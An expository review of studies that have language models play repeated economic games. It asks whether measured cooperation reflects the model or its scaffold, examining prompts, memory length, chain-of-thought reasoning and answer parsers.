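# Does a language model's strategic behaviour belong to the model or to its scaffold?

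## What is a scaffold, and what is a strategic disposition?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Since about 2023, researchers have had these models play the games that economists use to study people, making hundreds or thousands of decisions, and have described the models as cooperative, selfish or rational. These descriptions matter because companies now offer models as agents that shop, negotiate and settle disputes for their users, who would want to know how an agent treats the other side.

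A model cannot play a game by itself. Its weights, the numbers fixed by training, do not change during play, and it retains nothing between calls. Other software, called the scaffold or harness, has to write out the rules, keep a record of earlier rounds and turn the model's answer into a move. In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues equate an agentic model with the model plus the harness, which constructs prompts, processes answers, calls external tools and manages the state of the task. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, use the same division and call one model combined with one scaffold a system.

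The border between model and scaffold is partly a convention. Hardy and colleagues treat the same weights run at two levels of reasoning effort as two different models. Under a stricter definition, the model is only the trained network, and the effort level is part of the scaffold.

### One round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs below come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026). The first number in each cell is the player's own score, and the second is the partner's.

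| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defection earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if its payoffs follow the order T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the payoff of a lone cooperator. Repeated versions usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better by taking turns defecting than by both cooperating every round.

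Affonso uses the seventh round of a ten-round game as an example. The scaffold first builds a prompt from three blocks. The rules block states the number of rounds and describes the payoffs in words. It replaces "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters, here J and F, so that the names do not suggest an answer. The history block lists the earlier rounds: both players chose J in the first four, then the partner switched to F in rounds five and six while the player stayed with J. The last block is a request for a choice.

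The scaffold sends this text to the model, and the model returns text. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, wrote that mutual cooperation benefits both sides in the long run and picked J. GPT-5 Nano, a small model from OpenAI, wrote that defection is the dominant strategy and picked F. The scaffold turns each reply into a move by finding the letter and translating it back into cooperation or defection. It then looks up the payoffs for that move and the partner's, adds a line to the history and builds the prompt for round eight. *MINDGAMES* (2026), which documents a competition between game-playing agents, describes the same loop in general terms, in which a simulator stores the state of the game, presents it as text, receives an action as text and updates the state.

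The history block supplies the model's memory in this loop. Affonso's scaffold shows every earlier round. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show only the most recent rounds and vary the number shown (the history length) from 0 to 80. A scaffold could also store a summary, or search old notes and paste in the ones that seem relevant.

A scaffold's instructions can require the model to reason in writing before it decides, which is known as chain of thought. Liu and colleagues, for example, instruct the model to think about the rules, the past rounds and its long-term objective in at most 500 words, then to write its action on a new line in a fixed format. In reflection, the scaffold shows the model an earlier decision and its outcome, prompts it to review them, and lets it act again using the review. A scaffold can also provide tools. The model might request a short program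 that compares expected payoffs, and the scaffold runs the program and returns the result before the model chooses its move. All of these features can be changed without changing the model's weights.

### Other games, and what researchers measure in them

In the public goods game of Liu and colleagues, each of three players has 1 point and either keeps it or puts it into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and splits it equally among all three players. A player who contributes a point gets only half a point back from it, so each player does better by keeping it. But each player ends with 1.5 points if all three contribute, compared with 1 point if nobody does.

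In the classic trust game, an investor sends a trustee any part of 10 tokens, the amount triples, and the trustee decides how much to return. A self-interested trustee returns nothing, so an investor who foresees this sends nothing. Liu and colleagues use the same name for a game in which both players choose at the same time. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a player who defects on a cooperator can earn 20.

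In their version of the traveler's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 2 to 5, and both receive the lower claim. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives 2 more and the higher claimant 2 less. Each player does best by claiming one less than the other, which drives both claims down to 2, even though both would receive more if they each claimed 5.

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which an agent takes the cooperative action. Researchers decide which actions count as cooperative. In the traveler's dilemma, Liu and colleagues count only a claim of 5, so a claim of 4 lowers the rate as much as a claim of 2. The rate also depends on the partner. Over ten rounds, tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, cooperates 100% of the time with a partner who always cooperates and 10% of the time with one who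 always defects.

Exploitation means taking advantage of a partner who keeps cooperating. Equilibrium play means choosing actions from which no player would gain by deviating alone. In a single prisoner's dilemma, that means both players defect. In Affonso's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Equilibrium play calls for defection in a known last round, but defecting then also exploits a partner who is still cooperating.

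Someone who attributes a strategic disposition to an agent claims that it tends to do one of these things across situations. A disposition differs from an ability. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) separates capabilities (what a model would succeed at if it tried) from propensities (how it tends to behave). A model may be able to work out that defection is the equilibrium and still cooperate.

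### From the system to the model

Many studies observe that system S cooperated at rate r and infer that model M is cooperative. Affonso makes this inference explicitly. After 25 models had played 38 games through the same three-block prompt, he attributed "strategic personalities" to them, which he defines as "the revealed-preference dispositions that a language model brings to strategic interactions". This definition places the disposition in the model, but the data are the moves of 25 systems that share one kind of scaffold.

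A validity threat is a reason why a measurement may not support the conclusion drawn from it. Psychologists face this problem with personality tests. A questionnaire on extraversion, for example, is of little use unless people with high scores also behave in an extraverted way outside the test. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young apply this standard to tests in which researchers ask models how they would act in a described scenario. They argue that researchers who rely on such tests assume "scaffold-generalization", meaning that a model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside an agent's scaffold, and also assume that behaviour carries over from one situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider the first assumption strong and poorly supported, but concede that whether it holds is an open empirical question.

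Games give better evidence of a model's disposition than questionnaires, because the model makes decisions with consequences inside the game instead of predicting its own conduct. But researchers still have to assume that behaviour in one scaffold reflects the model's own disposition. If the same weights cooperate 90% of the time in one scaffold and 10% in another, neither rate alone is enough to tell whether the model is cooperative, and a researcher who tested only one scaffold could not notice the difference.

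The threat is much greater for claims about models than for claims about systems. A company buying a finished negotiating agent needs to know how that agent negotiates with its scaffold included. Hardy and colleagues make this point with generalizability theory, a statistical method for dividing the variation in scores among its sources. They treat a good fit between a model and a scaffold as part of what the buyer wants to measure, but as an error when the aim is to rank models independently of their scaffolds.

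A scaffold can interfere with inferring a model's strategic disposition from its recorded moves. It can change the game, how the model processes the game, or how the model's output becomes a move.

### Changing the game

A game includes a payoff table, what each player knows, and which strategies each player can carry out. The scaffold controls the last two.

Memory is the clearest example. Suppose that another round follows with probability δ and that both players cooperate until somebody defects, after which both defect for good. Lasting cooperation is then worth R/(1 − δ) to each player. A player who defects now gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Liu and colleagues set T, R, P and S at 300, 200, 100 and 0, so the threshold is 0.5. Their prompt gives a 99% chance of another round. At δ = 0.99,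 lasting cooperation is worth 20,000 points and defecting now is worth 10,200.

The calculation assumes that players can see what happened before. One remembered round is enough, since a player can cooperate after mutual cooperation and defect after anything else. With a history length of 0, nobody can reward or punish, so a player's choice has no effect on the partner's later choices and defection is the best action in every round. Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, cooperated in 2.7% of decisions when the scaffold showed no history and in 100% when it showed one round, with the same instructions to reason in both conditions. This jump is consistent with the model having a stable disposition, because the two conditions are different games. Similarly, a person who keeps agreements with partners who remember, and ignores them when nobody can, may be following one policy throughout.

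Whether the prompt says when the game ends has a similar effect. Affonso's prompt says there are ten rounds, so a player can reason backwards from the last round and conclude that it should defect in all of them. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) ran fifteen rounds but left the number out of the prompt. Its first version still compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for a game with a known end. The corrected version withdraws the comparison, because players who do not know when the game ends can cooperate in equilibrium if they expect it to go on long enough. Studies of "the repeated prisoner's dilemma" can therefore differ on what a rational player would do.

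### Changing how the model processes the game

A scaffold can also change only how the model arrives at its answer, leaving the information, payoffs and available strategies as they are. For example, when Liu and colleagues showed Gemma-3-12B no history, it cooperated in 99.9% of decisions if asked for the action alone, and in 2.7% if asked for written reasoning first. Defecting is the equilibrium strategy in both conditions. A researcher who used the first scaffold would report that the model cooperates almost unconditionally, while one who used the second would report that it plays close to equilibrium.

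This kind of difference is harder to reconcile with a claim about the model, because no change in the incentives explains it. The cooperation rates do not favour either the reading that the reasoning brings out the model's considered policy or the reading that the immediate answer shows its real inclination.

Wording can have a similar effect, which varies in size between models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun studied a bluffing game in which each player holds a secret number and may claim a higher one. They described the same incentives as a narrative, as a formal mechanism and as a bare list of payoffs. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed at a rate of 0.58 to 0.59 under all three descriptions when it held a low number. GPT-4o-mini's rate was 0.08 under the narrative and 0.65 to 0.67 under the other two. The cause is uncertain, because only the narrative contained the word "bluff", and the other versions displayed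 the range of permitted claims more prominently. Whatever the cause, GPT-4o-mini looks far more honest than Claude Haiku under the narrative and slightly less honest under the other descriptions, so the models' ranking depends on how the game is described.

### Changing how an output becomes a move

In the last step, a part of the scaffold called the parser extracts a move from the model's text. If it finds none, it needs a fallback, which can be mistaken for the model's choice.

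Pechon-Elkins and Chun found this in their own data. They had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), and Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from Moonshot, often used all of them on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer. In the prisoner's dilemma, the parser silently recorded empty answers as defection, which happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 decisions. Across all seven models, cooperation was 76% in the recorded data but between 89% and 95% among valid replies. In a sealed-bid auction, the parser's fallback happened to be the equilibrium bid, and it replaced 89% of Kimi K2's answers. The same failure to answer made the model look hostile in one game and perfectly rational in the other, and the researchers withdrew Kimi K2's entire strategic profile.

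When a parser cannot read a model's reply, its fallback rule determines the direction of the error. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) describes a parser that records unreadable replies as defection, so errors can only lower the measured cooperation. In the one model with complete records, none of 40,000 decisions needed the fallback. If a parser recorded unreadable replies as cooperation instead, errors could only raise the measured cooperation. An agent that produced only unreadable text would look like a pure defector under the first rule and a pure cooperator under the second.

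A parser can also misread a readable reply. The parser in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) removes marked reasoning and then takes the first standalone capital A or B as the answer. The reply "A cautious player would choose B" would count as A, because its first word is "A". The rule works when models answer with a single letter, but a scaffold that encourages explanations makes such sentences more likely.

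In a repeated game, a misrecorded move can also change later rounds, because it enters the history and the partner responds to it. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how models predict their opponents, therefore concludes that running a better parser over old replies cannot repair a finished game, and that correcting a condition requires new runs. In one of its conditions, a random move replaced one incomplete answer among 1,000 decisions. The study labels that condition's score "deployed-system payoff" to distinguish it from the performance of the model's correctly parsed actions.

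One setting can act at several of these points. A higher limit on reply length keeps the parser from losing some answers, and it also gives the model more room to reason. Giving the model a history of one round, where it had none, makes new strategies possible. Extending that history from forty rounds to eighty adds little that a player needs in order to reward or punish, but it doubles the record the model has to process before it answers.

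## What have studies concluded about models, and from which setups?

Affonso argues that models have strategic personalities, based on 826,990 decisions in 51,906 trials. The models behaved alike in many of the games. For instance, when two players had to settle on the same option, all 25 models did so between 62% and 85% of the time. But cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both figures pool ten games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games and a game about splitting a restaurant bill, although one of Affonso's charts labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates.

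The four larger Claude models all cooperated in between 69.0% and 71.5% of decisions. Over successive generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano) in OpenAI's small models, while it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. Affonso concludes that a model's strategic personality is mainly a product of its developer's training. This fits Anthropic's larger models better than the rest, because OpenAI's eight models span three quarters of the full range of cooperation rates, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated in 35.7% of decisions, compared with 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso also concedes that observational data cannot show what in the training caused the differences.

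Affonso describes three patterns at the end of ten-round games. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in every first round and in 56.9% of last rounds. The Gemini 3 models cooperated until the ninth round and then stopped completely. GPT-5 Nano's cooperation rate was at most 2.7% in any round. He interprets Claude's pattern as a sign that the model values cooperation for its own sake, though he allows that it may just not reason backwards from the end. Reciprocity could also explain the pattern, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner defected. A tit-for-tat player will also cooperate in the last round with anyone who cooperated in the ninth.

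### The setup behind the personalities

Affonso gave every model the same kind of three-block prompt with the full history. He used no system prompt (standing instructions that a scaffold places before the conversation). He set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.0. His methods and supplement describe no tools and no variation in memory. He had registered versions with other cover stories, goals and personality prompts, but did not run them at scale.

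Affonso tested two models with and without built-in reasoning, the only part of the setup he varied while keeping the weights the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of decisions without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.5% without it and 26.5% with it. Affonso counts each version as a separate model, so his 25 models are 23 trained networks. The small differences are mild evidence that cooperation is stable, but they come from two inexpensive models and one style of prompt.

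### Defection in one-shot dilemmas

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. It tested five models, one of them both with and without reasoning, in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. When the models played each game once, all the recent ones almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, and less often in the public goods game.

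The researchers then added arrangements that make cooperation rational for a selfish player. They scaled payoffs so that players get 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates. The average payoff was 0.07 in one-shot games, 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and 0.80 when players could sign contracts that attach payments to their actions. Tewolde and colleagues therefore focus their main conclusion on these arrangements, and they describe the models as able to recognise when cooperation is in their interest.

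The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own total points. The model replied with a percentage for each action, and the scaffold picked the move at random using those percentages as probabilities. The researchers also told every model except the non-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash to think step by step. They left testing agents with more elaborate scaffolds to future work.

A model that defects in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told to maximise its points has followed the instruction correctly, so its defection is weak evidence of what it would do without that instruction. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, measured the effect of such an instruction in a repeated game. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated in all 50 first-round trials under their neutral prompt, but in none after they added "Maximize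 your own number of points".

### Choosing moves and stating strategies

To find the rule behind a model's moves, Pal and colleagues asked each of five models for a single-letter move in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a previous round. They repeated every question 50 times. The five resulting frequencies form a memory-1 strategy, one that depends only on the last round. GPT-4o cooperated only in the first round and after mutual cooperation, so a single defection ended its cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only after a round in which it had cooperated and its partner had defected.

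The models chose moves, and the researchers assembled these strategies from those moves. Pal and colleagues contrast this method with that of Willis and colleagues, who had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe strategies in words and then turn the descriptions into Python functions that played the games.

Ordinary play shows a model's reactions only to situations that arise, so a game in which both sides always cooperate contains no information about retaliation. Asking a model how it would respond to every outcome covers the situations that didn't arise, and lets researchers calculate how its strategy would fare against opponents it never met. Pal and colleagues found that all five strategies were equilibria if the game went on forever, but only those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, remained equilibria if it lasted 100 rounds on average.

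A drawback of this method is that the scaffold gives the model a history that its own choices did not produce. Claude Sonnet 4 had to answer as a player who had just exploited a cooperating partner, which it never did when it chose freely under the neutral prompt. The method also assumes that only the previous round matters. To observe real games, the researchers had the models play one another with the full history in view. When the prompt gave ten rounds as the minimum, every model cooperated throughout. The inferred strategies predict this, but without any defections the games tested only two of the five frequencies. When the prompt gave ten rounds as the exact length, GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game. A memory-1 strategy does not depend on the round number, so it cannot represent this behaviour.

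A strategy stated in words is further removed from play. Once the model has written it as a program, the program makes every move, and the model can't depart from its plan. This is good evidence of the plan a model would recommend, but it doesn't show whether the same model would follow that plan when choosing round by round.

The table lists what each study held constant and what it changed. None of the three gave the models tools.

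| Study | Fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Affonso | Three-block prompt, full history, announced number of rounds, temperature 1.0 | Model, game, opponent, letters for the actions; built-in reasoning for two networks |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Goal of maximising own points, answers as percentages, temperature 1.0 | Model, game, co-players, arrangements for cooperation; reasoning for one network; two to four rounds of history and the chance of another round, in the prisoner's dilemma only |
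| Pal and colleagues | One-letter answers without explanation, settings that reduce randomness, L and R as action names | Model, payoffs, chance that the game ends, one or two rounds of history, added goals, known or unknown last round |

### Which disagreements come from the games?

In Affonso's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 69.0% of decisions and Gemini 3 Flash in 56.8%. Both models almost never cooperated in the one-shot games of *CoopEval*. Most of this difference comes from the games. In *CoopEval*'s repeated prisoner's dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.81 points per round and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.77. Constant mutual cooperation would average 2 points and constant mutual defection 1, so the same models cooperated most of the time when the game was repeated.

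Repetition does not fully explain the results. A known last round gives the same reason to defect as a one-shot game, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still cooperated in 32.2% of Affonso's last rounds. The model may have been repaying its partner for nine rounds of cooperation, or it may have cooperated because the prompt did not include a goal of maximising points. Pooling several games could also have contributed to the figure. Neither study ran the one-shot game both with and without that goal, which would help to separate these explanations.

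The games given to GPT-4o were much more alike. Pal and colleagues and Tewolde and colleagues both had it play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no known end, with the goal of maximising its own points. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0 in one study and 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the other, but both sets make cooperation sustainable once the chance of another round reaches 50%. In the first setup, GPT-4o cooperated in none of 50 opening rounds and in 15 of 50 trials after mutual cooperation. In the second, it earned 1.75 points per round. A constant defector would earn only about 1.4 against partners who cooperate once and then retaliate, so GPT-4o must have cooperated fairly often.

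Differences in setup could plausibly explain this. Tewolde and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning and noted in the prompt that the other player would see the move and might respond to it. Pal and colleagues asked for a one-letter answer. They also did not state the chance of another round, set the temperature to 0 instead of 1, and showed one past round instead of three, so the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible.

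Findings on Llama 3.3 70B conflict more sharply. Affonso calls it "anti-reciprocal" because it cooperated less often after its partner cooperated (14.3%) than after its partner defected (22.2%). In the ten-round games of Pal and colleagues, it cooperated in every round with every partner. Both scaffolds gave the model the number of rounds and the full history, and Pal and colleagues used the same payoffs as Affonso's standard prisoner's dilemma.

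The choice of opponents cannot account for this, since the 14.3% refers to partners who had just cooperated. Pooling ten games cannot account for it either. Llama's cooperation in Affonso's data averaged 19.9%, with a standard deviation of 9.9 points across trials, so at most about 2% of its trials can have reached 90% cooperation. Four of the ten games were prisoner's dilemmas, and full cooperation in those would have produced a much larger spread.

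The remaining factors are mostly part of the setup, including the temperature, the form of the answer and the action names. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter that stands for cooperation could change from one round to the next. If so, a model could seem to reward defection when it was only copying a letter from the history. The data do not show whether this happened, but they are a poor basis for attributing an anti-reciprocal disposition to Llama's weights.

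### The case for a common setup

The comparisons are still useful despite these conflicts. If two systems share a scaffold, a game and a set of opponents, and differ only in their model, any reliable difference in their play comes from the model. When one model cooperates almost fifty times as often as another under the same prompt, the prompt alone cannot explain the difference. The comparisons are also useful to a company that keeps its scaffold and replaces the model. In Affonso's setup, switching from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would reduce cooperation from 50.3% to 6.3%.

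Affonso's choice of prompt also has some support. He adapted it from earlier work by Akata and colleagues. Pal and colleagues report that in that work, renaming the actions and replacing points with dollars or coins did not change how GPT-4 played. Affonso also drew the letters at random, so any bias a model has towards one letter should average out. But Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a small chance that the game would end. Pal and colleagues saw no such effect in GPT-4o.

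A fair comparison also requires every model to face the same opponents, which was not the case in Affonso's study. Sixteen models, mostly inexpensive ones, played one another, themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. The nine frontier models played only the fixed strategies. This affects the gap in cooperation of about 30 percentage points between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude models. Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for Haiku's. If Haiku had faced the same mix of cooperation and defection as Opus and reacted to each as it did, it would have cooperated in about 51% of rounds after the first instead of 37%, closing nearly half of the gap to Opus's 68%. The models themselves caused part of the difference in their partners' behaviour, because a reciprocating partner cooperates more with a model that cooperates.

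Even when every model is tested in the same setup, the details of that setup might affect the results. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, five models each played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against themselves, with all payoffs multiplied by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This scaling leaves the incentives unchanged, so standard theory predicts no effect. But cooperation changed substantially, often in opposite directions for different models. The researchers concluded that measured cooperation should not be treated as a fixed trait of a model, whereas Affonso had inferred personalities from games played at one scale.

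## How much does memory change the same model's play?

Game theory makes a firm prediction about the effect of the first remembered round and a much weaker one about the effect of further rounds. Grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for good, can sustain cooperation between selfish players when the chance of another round is at least (T − R)/(T − P). Here T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, and P is the payoff for mutual defection.

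The prompts in Liu and colleagues' experiments state a 99% chance of another round, which is above the threshold at which selfish players could sustain cooperation in all four games. In the public goods game, a player who keeps the point gets 2 in that round instead of 1.5, then 1 in every later round, so the threshold is 0.5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, a player who claims 4 against a claim of 5 gets 6 instead of 5, but both players claim 2 from then on, so the threshold is 0.25. In the trust game, the threshold is 0.625 for a player who can earn 20 by defecting.

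Players can follow grim trigger even if they see only the previous round. One defection leads to a round of mutual defection, which leads to another, so the punishment never ends, even though players can no longer see the original defection. If players see no past rounds, they can't retaliate, so a selfish player should always defect.

Longer histories add no reason to defect, because a player who sees 80 rounds can ignore 79 of them. They also do not guarantee cooperation, because constant mutual defection is an equilibrium at every history length, since nobody gains by being the only cooperator. The payoffs alone therefore cannot explain a drop in cooperation as the history grows, but the players may still be in equilibrium.

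### Seven models at nine history lengths

Liu and colleagues tested seven open models: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI), Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout (Meta), Gemma-3-12B (Google), Mistral-7B (Mistral) and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Alibaba). In each run, two or three copies of one model played each other for up to 500 rounds. The scaffold showed them the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds and instructed them to reason before each move. Each combination of model, game and history length had three runs. The table gives cooperation rates, in percent, for seven of the 28 pairs of model and game.

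| Model and game | 0 rounds visible | 1 | 2 | 10 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 2.9 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 0.2 | 100 | 50.8 | 32.8 | 6.9 |
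| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 25.9 | 98.3 | 88.9 | 34.7 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |

Without any history, most models came close to the predicted defection in the public goods and trust games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all except Gemma-3-12B still cooperated in 36% to 82% of decisions. This may be less irrational than it looks, because the published prompt tells each player that the other will see its move in later rounds, and the paper gives no separate wording for a history length of 0. A player who believes the prompt has a reason to cooperate even if it cannot see past moves itself.

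With one visible past round, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose to at least 99% in all seven models. But in the public goods game, Gemma-3-12B never contributed with one visible round and contributed 74% of the time with two. Grim trigger is available with either one or two visible rounds, so the second round changed the model's play even though cooperation was already possible.

Liu and colleagues found that cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 model-game pairs as the visible history grew beyond two rounds, an effect they call the memory curse. Between 2 and 80 visible rounds, the median fall in these 18 pairs was about 39 percentage points, with a range from 3 points (Mistral-7B in the trust game) to 85 (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). Much of the fall can occur at short history lengths. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 84.9% with three visible rounds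 to 36.2% with five, so a ten-round game that shows the full history would already pass through this range.

The researchers call the other ten pairs immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more. The label fits most of them at history lengths of 2 or more, although Qwen2.5-Coder-32B dipped to 90.2% in the trust game. A model could be immune in one game and not in another. GPT-OSS-120B cooperated fully in the prisoner's dilemma at every length from 1 to 80, but almost stopped cooperating in the other three games. Even Llama-3.3-70B kept cooperating in only three games, the exception being the trust game.

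Cooperation sometimes fell much more sharply than earnings. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma fell from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average earnings fell only from 4.85 to 3.97 points per round. The players had mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4, which the strict measure counts as defection. In the trust game, by contrast, Gemma-3-12B's earnings fell from 8.59 to 5.19 points, not far above the 4 points for mutual defection.

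Three runs are also too few to measure some of these rates precisely. In the public goods game with 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 5.2% of decisions in the main experiment. A later comparison in the same paper reports 21.2% for this condition, with a standard deviation of 22.3 points. The large falls are well beyond this noise, but a difference of 10 or 15 points between two history lengths often is not.

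### What a long record does

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to a feedback loop. When players see only the last two rounds, a defection leaves the prompt after two more rounds, and they can start afresh. When they see 80, the defection stays in the prompt and can justify retaliation, which adds more defections to the record. In the trust game, Gemma-3-12B reasoned at a history length of 2 that switching to cooperation might break a pattern of defection. At a length of 80, in round 256, it decided to keep mirroring its partner's defection for a steady 4 points.

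To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, the researchers kept 80 rounds in the trust game's prompt but replaced the older ones with invented records of mutual cooperation. When only the last two rounds were real, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, Llama-4-Scout's from 2.2% to 87.9% and Gemma-3-12B's from 9.5% to 84.0%. GPT-OSS-20B's reached only 36.3%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 34.8% to 45.4%. With 40 real rounds, the rates for Gemma-3-12B and Llama-4-Scout were again below 12%.

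A long prompt alone therefore does not stop these models from cooperating. But the invented records also added false evidence of cooperation, besides hiding old defections. All five models cooperated more with these records than when they could see only two real rounds, where Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated in 50.8% of decisions. A player whose partner seems to have cooperated 78 times in a row has good reason to trust that partner, so the higher rates may be a sensible response to the false evidence. The experiment does not establish that the models give old defections too much weight.

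In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented histories that mixed mutual defection with mutual cooperation, in roughly the same proportions as real play. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 3.1% of decisions after the mixed history, compared with 41.8% after the purely cooperative one. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout almost always cooperated after both.

Another experiment paired a copy of a model that saw two rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the copy with the shorter memory cooperated more in all five models tested, by between 10 and 28 percentage points. For Llama-4-Scout, the short-memory copy cooperated in 32.3% of decisions and the long-memory copy in 4.2%. The partner's behaviour cannot explain this gap, because the more cooperative copy faced the less cooperative partner. The players' roles might explain part of it, because the researchers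 describe the trust game's payoffs as depending on the role, and Player 1 always had the short memory.

The public goods game has no such roles, and its results were more mixed. When one player with a short memory played with two with long memories, GPT-OSS-20B's short-memory copy contributed in 37.7% of decisions and the other copies in 5.0%. The gap was 22 percentage points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma-3-12B and less than 1 for Llama-4-Scout. Llama-3.3-70B almost always contributed in every position.

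### The part played by reasoning and training

Liu and colleagues also counted words in 378,000 pieces of the models' written reasoning. Words such as "betray" and "risk" were about as common with 80 visible rounds as with two, although the researchers had expected that a long record might make the models more suspicious. Words such as "trust" and "mutual" became rarer, by 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50.4% of the terms counted in the immune pairs, compared with 34.0% in the others. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because its list of forward-looking terms includes phrases about continuing to cooperate, which players who cooperate are more likely to write.

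The researchers therefore changed the model's reasoning directly, by training a small set of additional weights for Mistral-7B on 1,751 selected examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, this raised cooperation in that game from 50.3% to 99.9%. Cooperation also rose in games absent from the training data: from 34.8% to 100% in the trust game, from 85.3% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma.

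The researchers filtered the training examples by style of reasoning, not by final move, but 98% of those that passed ended in cooperation. The training may therefore have taught Mistral-7B to cooperate as much as to think ahead. Either way, the same scaffold had a very different effect once the weights changed, so how strongly a model reacts to a long record depends partly on the model.

*The Memory Curse* also includes a run without chain of thought, in which the models gave only their move. In its best-known result, from the trust game with 80 visible rounds, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of decisions without chain of thought and in 6.9% with it. The researchers picked this game because it had the largest gap for that model. Across all 28 pairs at the same history length, cooperation was higher without chain of thought in 17, lower in four and equal in seven. By contrast with Llama,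 Gemma-3-12B never contributed to the public goods game without chain of thought, and contributed 53% of the time with it.

The results without reasoning show an anomaly at a history length of 3. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated fully in the trust game at every length from 1 to 80 except 3, where the rate was 60.9%. Gemma-3-12B contributed to the public goods game only at a length of 3, at a rate of 79.2%. Several other models also break their pattern at this length, and their rates there resemble those of the runs with reasoning. The paper does not discuss the anomaly. The models might respond differently to three rounds, but a mix-up of prompts would produce the same pattern.

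*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, looked for the stage of training at which the decline appears. It compared three versions of each of seven open models: a base version trained only to continue text, a second also trained on example answers, and a third trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds, with either two or 40 past rounds visible. Averaged over the six games with two possible actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 point in the base versions, 8 points in the second versions and 11 points in the third.

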